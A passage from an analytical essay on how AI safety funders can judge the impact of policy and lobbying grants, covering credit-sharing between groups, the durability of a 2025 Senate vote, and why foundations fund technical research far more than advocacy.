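Some researchers avoid relying on a single case by studying many issues at once. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three other political scientists published the best-known study of this kind, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, in 2009. They asked Washington lobbyists which issue they had most recently worked on, so the sample included dull issues as well as famous ones. They followed the resulting 98 issues for four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about them. Policy didn't change at all on about 60% of the issues. The lobbyists'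 resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and failed campaigns.

Money could still matter a good deal. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, and a group that expects rich opponents will raise more, so the effects of spending can cancel out. But a funder can't expect a bigger budget to be reliably associated with more wins.

The study is more useful for setting a baseline. If policy on most lobbied issues doesn't change in four years, a win for the Washington group's bill would be surprising. Defending existing policy is easier than changing it, so a funder should usually be slower to credit a group with stopping a change. The freeze doesn't fit this pattern neatly because it was already in a bill that Republicans were determined to pass, so opponents of the freeze needed 51 votes to keep the law as it was.

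For *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang collected data on all federal energy legislation and the energy industry's lobbying during the 2007–2008 Congress. Kang then fitted a model in which companies with different stakes choose how much to spend on changing a policy's chances of becoming law. Spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on those chances. The average return on it was still over 130%, because energy policies are worth so much to the companies.

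A $500,000 campaign that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a law the funder values at $1 billion would be worth $1 million, twice its cost. If such laws passed 10% of the time without a campaign, a funder would need about 1.4 million cases with a campaign and as many without to detect the effect by comparing how often the laws passed. Earlier experiments in two state legislatures found no sign that lobbyists changed anyone's position, but even a few hundred legislators would be too few to detect an effect this small.

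Kang's estimate depends on a model, and Kang uses what a company chooses to spend as partial evidence of its stake. An energy company also knows roughly what a tax credit is worth to it, whereas the $1 billion in the example is a foundation's guess about a catastrophe that may never happen. A funder could therefore use the same arithmetic to justify almost any campaign.

### Judging a set of grants

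Teles and Schmitt prefer portfolio evaluation, which judges grants as a set over the long term. This stops a funder from rewarding a group for good luck or dropping one for bad luck. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they also advise betting on a wide range of groups and strategies. Teles told Firetail that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

Averaging results across campaigns removes some of the luck but doesn't give funders a baseline. Twenty campaigns that each have a 12% chance of winning will average 2.4 wins, and 20 useless ones will average 2.0. The useful set has a 21% chance of at least four wins, and the useless set has a 13% chance. Teles and Schmitt borrow the investing term "alpha", the return above the average. Investors can look up the average, but a funder would have to build one, perhaps by following the groups it narrowly turned down.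 In AI policy, the funded and unfunded groups mostly work on the same bills, so they would all have the same 99–1 vote on their records.

A funder that paid for several groups in the same policy fight can more easily judge whether they made a difference together, because it doesn't first have to divide the credit among them.

### When the shares add up to more than the whole

Groups can all be honest about their influence on a policy change and still claim more than 100% of the credit between them. Suppose one group writes a legal memo against a bad clause and another runs a phone campaign against it. Each group works out its credit by estimating how much lower the chance of success would have been without its own work.

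| Chance of defeating the clause | The two need each other | The two overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 20% | 20% |
| One group, either one | 30% | 70% |
| Both groups | 80% | 75% |
| Credit each group can claim | 50 points | 5 points |
| Sum of the claims | 100 points | 10 points |
| What the two achieved together | 60 points | 55 points |

In the first case, senators ignore the memo unless people phone about it, and the callers have nothing precise to ask for without the memo. Each group can truthfully say that it added 50 points, but together they added 60. In the second case, either group alone would have had nearly the same effect as both, so each appears to have added almost nothing.

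A funder that backs both groups should count the joint result once, against the joint cost. If it gave each group $500,000, it paid $1 million for 60 points, or about $17,000 a point. Adding up the two groups' reports would overstate the result as 100 points, at $10,000 each.

For renewals, the funder needs the other figure. If the groups overlap and one will carry on regardless, dropping the other loses only five points, and the funder can probably spend the money better elsewhere. But a funder that judges each group separately might drop both for adding so little, and lose 55 points.

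When different funders pay for the two groups, they can split the credit using a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s. Each group's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the groups could have joined. If the groups need each other, the first to join adds 10 points and the second adds 50, so each gets 30 of the 60 points. If their work overlaps, each gets 27.5.

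Funders of AI policy have good reason to agree on a rule like this. ARI lists three organisations among its supporters, including Open Philanthropy, and Encode lists seven, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If all ten reported the defeat of the freeze in their annual reports, each could be telling the truth, but a donor who read all ten could count the same success ten times.

The inputs are usually hard to determine, and here nobody knows whether LawAI and the phone campaign needed each other or overlapped. No AI safety funder seems to have paid for the calls from Bannon's listeners. If those calls would have been enough alone, grants achieved very little that Monday, however the credit is divided among grantees. Transformer wrote that AI safety groups deserved "a lot of credit", but described the vote mainly as a win for opponents of big technology companies. It speculated that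 a freeze limited to laws about extreme risks would have passed. That Monday, before Blackburn withdrew, it had written that AI safety groups kept losing every major policy fight.

### Whether the win lasts

The credit for July 2025 also depends on later events. Supporters of the freeze tried again through the annual defence bill and failed in December, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Trump warned states that month not to regulate AI. By June 2026 they were increasingly doing so anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Encode now counts laws in California, New York and Illinois among its wins.

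Congress kept returning to the idea of overriding state laws. A bipartisan House draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal attempts to override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

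A funder could count the years a policy win lasts instead of counting wins. If Congress has a 10% chance each year of overriding the states, the win has a 59% chance of lasting five years. At 25% a year, it has a 24% chance. The alternative was also temporary, since Blackburn's compromise would have expired in 2030. If a state law is still in force in 2028, the people who defended state laws in December 2025 and afterwards will deserve some of the credit, so the groups that won in July can't claim all of those years. They can claim some credit for the alliance, which was much the same in December and didn't have to be rebuilt.

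A federal override wouldn't necessarily undo what the funders wanted. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have cancelled state AI laws, but would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks stalled within weeks. If a law like that passes in 2027, a funder that recorded the 99–1 vote as a success will have to decide whether losing the state laws was a defeat. That will depend mostly on how well the federal regulator does its job, which could take several more years to find out.

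## How much money policy work gets, and whether caution explains it

A funder that can't tell whether its last policy grant worked has a reason to make fewer of them. Several advocates argue that AI safety funders have done this for years, funding research generously while leaving political work short of money. Others in the field think the funders were right to be careful. Both sides cite figures, most of which are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

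### What the public figures count

Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of two public lists. One has 189 grants worth $324.3 million from the fund for AI, and the other has 43 grants worth $85.0 million from a fund for catastrophic risks generally. The second total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks in September, apparently because Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some grants. Neither list separates technical research from policy.

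Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025, $351 million, has the same problem, because policy grants may be counted under "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations) or left out altogether. The "over $1 billion" in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) covers every cause the organisation supports, so it can't be compared with the $1 billion expected for AI in 2026.

Manifund has also built a grant database, which according to *Announcing Trace* covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders since 2003. Users can sort grants by cause, but Manifund warns in *Trace* that AI did most of the categorising and may have made mistakes. The database also includes Manifund's guesses for funders that don't report. For one of these, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it lists $47 million in total but itemises only 9%, so readers can't tell how much of the rest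 went to policy.

A tally of the field's history, published in July 2026, tried to separate the two kinds of work. For 2023 it shows $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, so governance received 43% of the combined amount. It also found that governance produced fewer papers per dollar than the field's average.

That finding is very weak evidence that governance had plenty of money. The tally counted papers by keyword on a preprint server that technical researchers use for nearly everything. Lawyers and think tanks mostly publish elsewhere, and a lobbyist may publish nothing, so governance would look overfunded on this measure even if it had far too little money. By the same method, interpretability got about 37 times as much attention as its $1 million in grants would predict. Much interpretability research happens inside AI companies, which don't need grants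 for it.

The tally also shows a 46-fold rise in governance money between 2018 and 2023, but that figure depends on the starting year, since in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The most useful number in the tally is perhaps the $326 million for fieldbuilding, 43% of all itemised grants, because anyone calculating a ratio of technical to policy money first has to decide how to classify it.

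Named grants at least show the minimum funding for each kind of work. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment research organisation), more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. A clear policy example from 2025 is $11.5 million over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the grant record.

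| Kind of work | Minimum figure | How it was counted | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $240M | Three grants Coefficient Giving announced in 2026 | All its other technical grants, and other funders |
| Policy research, with some advocacy and journalism | $16.5M | Coefficient Giving in 2025: the $11.5M grant and five others of over $1M each | Smaller grants, at least two others of unknown size, and other funders |
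| Campaigning by charities | No total | Not counted | Everything |
| Lobbying by 501(c)(4) groups | $310,000 | One group's lobbying in 2025, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund | Other groups, and work that isn't legally lobbying |

The rows cover different years, so dividing one by another would not give a meaningful ratio. Some grants could also go in either of the first two rows. Epoch AI, for example, publishes data on the progress of AI that both researchers and officials use, and it is getting $68 million over three years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists CSET among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a technical research group, so a dollar that a foundation gives to CSET could count as policy money and then again as technical money.

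### Three claims about the split

A 2026 guide for donors reported that only three of the 158 grants on Coefficient Giving's AI list for 2025 were for policy, based on a search for the word "policy". A commenter soon named five more, each over $1 million, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and to Global Shield for advocacy on catastrophic risks. That makes at least eight, or 5% of the 158. The list has since grown to 189 as Coefficient Giving added back-dated grants.

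Counting grants also ignores their size. The $11.5 million grant is nearly seven times the average on the list and makes up 3.5% of the list's total value. The author replied that the search was mainly for 501(c)(4) groups, and that all the organisations the commenter had named were charities. The guide still looks right about 501(c)(4) groups, since the only notable grant it found to one was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

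People also often claim that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to advocacy. Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, so 3% would be about $17 million. The claim is probably true of foundation money if advocacy means lobbying by 501(c)(4) groups, but it could easily be false if advocacy includes charities that campaign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now works mainly on communications and policy, had a budget of about $7.5 million a year on one older estimate, so it could account for nearly half of that $17 million.

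Green-Lowe, the former director of the Center for AI Policy, estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. The ratio is based on the number of people, not funding, and leaves out technical research. It also depends on how one classifies people like the staff of the Washington group, who write memos on incident reporting and then brief congressional staff on them. Green-Lowe counts fewer than 60 advocates. If there were 60 advocates and 180 researchers, reclassifying 30 of the researchers as advocates would lower the ratio from 3 to 1.7.

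The claims exaggerate the same pattern. Foundations have spent far more on technical research than on policy, and very little on lobbying.

### A donor who wanted to fund advocacy

If policy work gets less money because it is hard to evaluate, funding should fall as the work shifts from writing papers to persuading people. It roughly does, but several other explanations would account for the same pattern. The most direct evidence that being hard to evaluate affects funding decisions comes from a donor who was not trying to avoid political work.

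Dickens, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), argues that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. Dickens prefers political advocacy to protests in principle, but describes advocacy as harder to evaluate, partly because the people involved have more reason to mislead each other. In late September, Dickens started looking seriously at groups that can't take tax-deductible gifts, and by late October still had too many open questions to recommend one. Dickens found Americans for Responsible Innovation "pretty opaque" about what it did, and tentatively favoured ControlAI, a group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, partly because it was the most transparent.

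Dickens admits to being unqualified to evaluate AI policy organisations, and Coefficient Giving can learn far more about them than an individual can. Still, Dickens was already convinced of the case for advocacy but got stuck on which group to choose, which is good evidence that the difficulty of evaluating these groups isn't just an excuse.

### What tax law explains

US law limits how much 501(c)(3) charities may lobby and bars them from taking any part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) group may take some part in politics as long as social welfare remains its main purpose, but its donors get no tax deduction. Most private foundations, company matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts in which donors take the deduction now and choose the recipients later) can't give much to such groups.

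The donor guide gives an example of what the lost deduction costs. A donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. Under rules in force since 2026, the first $25,000 (0.5% of income) is not deductible. The other $975,000 is deductible at 35%, which saves $341,250 in federal tax. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, the same as a nondeductible gift of $658,750 to a lobbying group.

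The lobbying group has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to make up the difference. That handicap matters, but it is too small to explain why research groups raise tens of millions while some lobbying groups spend a few hundred thousand. It can disappear for small gifts. For example, someone with an income of $3 million whose donations total $15,000 in a year gets no deduction, whichever group receives the money. The calculation is different for donors who give shares, because of capital gains tax.

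The law matters much more for money that donors have already given away. Most of Dickens's charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, which can't support political groups however good they are. If the people who got rich from AI put their money into such funds or private foundations, much of it will be unavailable for lobbying before anyone evaluates a group.

Gifts to charities that campaign without much lobbying are as deductible as gifts to a research lab, yet one commenter on the donor guide thought that most such charities doing advocacy on extinction risk were also short of money, with MIRI a possible exception. If that is right, the tax rules are only part of the reason. The shortage isn't the same everywhere. ControlAI, a 501(c)(4), has been accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, which a group desperate for money would be unlikely to do.

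### What reputation explains

Unlike small donors, large funders have reputations to protect. According to one account, Open Philanthropy had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks by January 2025, including the Foundation for American Innovation. Its giving fits a concern for its reputation fairly well, since it funded research institutes, a journalism programme and a bipartisan lobbying group, and seems to have avoided street protest and partisan campaigns.

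Concerns about reputation also affect the figures. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in 2024 that the fund's "EA brand", its association with the effective altruism movement, made it difficult to publicise policy grants. Many of these grants counted as fieldbuilding, and the public descriptions didn't make their purpose clear. The public lists therefore probably understate policy work, and outsiders' complaints about them may partly reflect this discretion.

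### Who makes the grants

Green-Lowe thinks funders prefer research because most of their staff come from research. Using rough weights, he estimates that they have nearly four researchers for every political expert. He found one person who definitely had expertise in political advocacy, five who might have, and ten with some incidental experience such as an internship. He counted the first as one expert, the five as half an expert each and the ten as 15% each, for a total of five. By similar rules he counted 19 researchers.

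The ratio depends heavily on how political experience is weighted. If only the definite expert counts, it is at least 15 to 1. If everyone with any political experience counts in full, there are 19 researchers and 16 people with political experience. Green-Lowe also included posts that Longview Philanthropy had not yet filled. People with political experience are in the minority on all of these counts, and people with experience of winning a vote were clearly scarce.

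Green-Lowe notes that the funders also made about three research grants for every advocacy grant, and concludes that the staff's backgrounds probably explain their choices. But the hiring and the grants could both follow from an older belief about the problem. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field to two institutes that saw aligning a very capable AI with human values as an extremely difficult technical problem. It contrasts this with climate change and animal welfare, which campaigners treated as social problems from early on. A funder who accepted the institutes' view would hire researchers and fund research, without either decision causing the other.

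His complaint about outside advisers is easier to act on. Funders do consult people with political experience, but some of these advisers are first-time congressional fellows, and grantmakers don't have to record why they ignored an adviser's view. Requiring a sentence of explanation would take almost no effort. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. If its advocacy grants grow quickly under him, Green-Lowe's explanation will look more plausible, although politics has changed so much since 2025 that the growth might have happened anyway.

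### Who applies

The manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said it made fewer policy grants because it received few applications for them, which he called the "boring answer". He didn't think this was clearly bad, because policy had many good organisations offering jobs while technical safety had only a handful, so junior people in policy could find a job and didn't need a stipend to work alone.

That explanation is reasonable for a fund that specialised in small grants to individuals, but it is much weaker for funders that could pay for whole organisations. One reader of the donor guide, with five or six years' experience of lobbying and good contacts in British government departments, had seen only one or two suitable openings in six to twelve months. People like that won't apply for grants unless somebody first funds the organisation that would employ them.

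Some of the policy candidates who did apply were weak. The best-known example is the Center for AI Policy, which made hiring mistakes. But Favaloro also found surprisingly few excellent technical projects, so a lack of good candidates can't explain much of the gap between the two fields. Technical funding grew very fast once Coefficient Giving encouraged its grantees to make bigger plans and went looking for founders. Nobody knows how policy groups would have responded to the same treatment.

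### How far to trust an uncertain estimate

An unbiased funder that knows its estimates for policy grants are bad should still treat policy and technical applications differently, and it can calculate how differently.

Measure each grant by the good it does per dollar, in units where the average application scores 1. True values vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1, and the funder declines anything it expects to score below 2. An investigator now estimates that an application scores 5. The best revised value lies somewhere between the average and the estimate:

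revised value = average + (estimate − average) × spread² / (spread² + error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of true values, and the error is the standard deviation of the investigator's mistakes. With an error of 1, the last fraction is 1/2 and the revised value is 3. With an error of 3, the fraction is 1/10 and the revised value is 1.4. The funder should accept the first application and decline the second, even though both had the same estimate.

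| Investigator's error | An estimate of 5 becomes | Estimate needed to reach a bar of 2 | Grants made per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3 | 79 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 11 | 0.8 |

If a fair funder judges technical applications with an error of 1 and policy applications with an error of 3, it will make about 100 technical grants for every policy grant, even though the two sets of applications are equally good. In each set, about 159 of the 1,000 applications truly score above 2, but the funder can't identify the ones in policy.

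So uncertainty justifies doubt about any single policy grant, but it isn't evidence that policy work as a whole is worse. The average in the formula has to come from another source, and when the error is large, that average almost entirely determines the decision. Suppose another funder believes the average policy application scores 3. With the same error of 3, this funder will decline an application only if its estimate is below −7. The two funders can read the same file and reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the value of advocacy in general, even if they agree about the applicant.

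The calculation also doesn't support Green-Lowe's suggestion that funders who can't tell plausible advocacy groups apart should fund all of them. If the average application scores 1, a random handful will also average about 1, which is half of what the funder could get elsewhere.

The result also depends on the spread. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund is willing to bet on niche policy proposals because most may be ignored but one might influence a national government. If policy grants vary that much, their spread may be 3 instead of 1. An estimate of 5 with an error of 3 then becomes 3, and the grant clears the bar. People who believe in advocacy usually expect a few grants to matter enormously, which is a good reason to discount less. But a wide spread also includes grants that do a lot of harm.

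A funder can partly settle the question by getting better estimates. If more calls and a look at the group's emails could reduce the error from 3 to 1 on the policy application that the funder declined at 1.4, the application would then have about a 17% chance of clearing the bar. On a $500,000 request, that chance is worth roughly $14,500 to the funder, which would pay for 145 hours of checking at $100 an hour.

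But an investigator's time may be worth much more than $100 an hour. If there are only 60 investigators, the top of Hazell's range, each handles around $30 million a year, or about $15,000 per working hour. At that rate, spending 145 hours on one advocacy group delays more than $2 million of other grants. A field with few investigators will therefore do too little vetting, even though better vetting is valuable. More calls also can't remove all of the error, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the group.

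### The case that advocacy is underfunded

The argument for spending more on advocacy is that a large budget for research and a small one for legislation could waste much of the research. An AI company can ignore an excellent safety paper, particularly if the method is slow or expensive and its competitors don't use it. Legislation can make the method compulsory, and it may also slow development enough to give researchers more time.

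Green-Lowe adds that there is more policy research than there are people to use it. He lists eleven "orphaned" proposals that academics made, often years ago, and that nobody has drafted in detail or presented to officials. Having someone write the bill for such a proposal would probably help more than publishing another report on it.

Dickens suggests that the value of an extra dollar may be roughly inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If technical research were ten times as important as advocacy but got fifty times as much money, the next dollar would then do five times as much good in advocacy. This assumes that there are competent people for the extra dollar to pay, and that the rule holds for a field that may need a minimum size before it can do anything.

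Technical research also gets support from technology companies, which are unlikely to pay a group to lobby for rules they oppose. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all back a British government fund for alignment research. If foundations also decline to fund that lobbying, only individual donors are left.

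The AI industry spends heavily on lobbying. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025. Eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year, or about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund spent slightly less than $320,000 on lobbying in the whole year. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern", but House and Senate negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

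The gap between these sums is enormous on any count and gives useful context, but a funder can't work out from it how much a safety group needs. The $92 million covers hundreds of organisations with different aims, and the eight companies lobby about much more than AI. The $310,000 is only a fraction of what advocacy costs, since the Center for AI Policy alone had an annual budget of $1.6 million. In the past, money has also explained little of who wins lobbying fights.

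The strongest argument against waiting until funders can evaluate advocacy properly may be that advocacy could no longer be useful by then. Groups need years to earn officials' trust, and if dangerous systems arrive soon, money that comes in 2028 may be too late to build these groups.

### The case for caution

The "especially high bar" that Open Philanthropy set for 501(c)(4) groups follows from the shortage that advocates describe, though it sounds like prejudice. If few donors can give money that groups may spend freely on lobbying, a funder should save that money for its best use.

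The possibility of harm raises the bar further, especially for a large funder, because all of its grantees are associated with it. Suppose an advocacy grant of $500,000 has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that makes every other grantee 1% less effective. Across $409 million of grants, that 1% is worth about $4.1 million, so the expected loss is about $205,000, or 41% of the grant. The 5% and 1% are invented but not absurd.

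A donor with $500,000 and no other grantees faces almost none of that risk. So Coefficient Giving can be right to decline a group that an individual would be right to support. The largest funder's caution is then a reason for more donors to enter the field, and is a problem mainly if other donors copy its decisions.

Policy funding can also grow too fast. Good advocates have long records in government, and a field can't train them in a year. A funder that doubled the budget of every policy group today might mostly raise salaries and repeat the Center for AI Policy's hiring mistakes on a larger scale. Technical research has the same problem, but a technical team can spend extra money on computing power, while a lobbying group can't use it to gain more of a committee's trust.

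Caution is a strong argument when a funder is deciding on one group, and it supports the high bar for 501(c)(4) money, but it is a much weaker defence of small total budgets year after year. Caution can justify declining most applicants in 2023, but a funder that found advocacy promising and hard to judge should then have hired people who could judge it, instead of being nearly as uninformed about the applicants of 2025. Open Philanthropy only brought in a governance expert in April 2025, when AI regulation had been front-page news for two years.

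### What the political money of 2026 changed

Most of the complaints about advocacy predate the 2026 campaign and are now out of date for election spending. Anthropic seeded the Public First network with $20 million, about 65 times what the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund had spent on lobbying the year before. Donors on both sides gave tens of millions with no tax deduction, which suggests that reluctance had held donors back more than the tax rules had.

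The money did less for the kind of work the Washington group does, because a super PAC mostly buys advertising for and against candidates. The roughly $15 million that Public First spent in a single New York primary would have funded the Center for AI Policy for more than nine years at its last budget. The candidates who won in November will need people to explain what an incident report should contain, and election money doesn't pay for that.

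The law caps direct gifts to a candidate at $7,000 a person, so a thousand ordinary donors can give a campaign far more than one billionaire can. Groups that advise donors have started to organise many people to give this way. One adviser estimates that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups, but the guide that repeats the estimate hadn't checked it. Given errors as large as those in the table, a funder should heavily discount the factor of five.

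Independence from the companies is now scarcer than money in some parts of the field. A group that depends on Anthropic's network will find it awkward to demand rules that Anthropic opposes, whatever the company intends. The older funders have also drawn closer together. In 2026 Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and he is covering $29 million of its $63 million. The fund is the grantmaker that Dickens trusts most, and one of the few with a record of backing campaigns against extinction risk. A policy group that both Coefficient Giving and the fund turn down has fewer independent places to go than the number of funders suggests.
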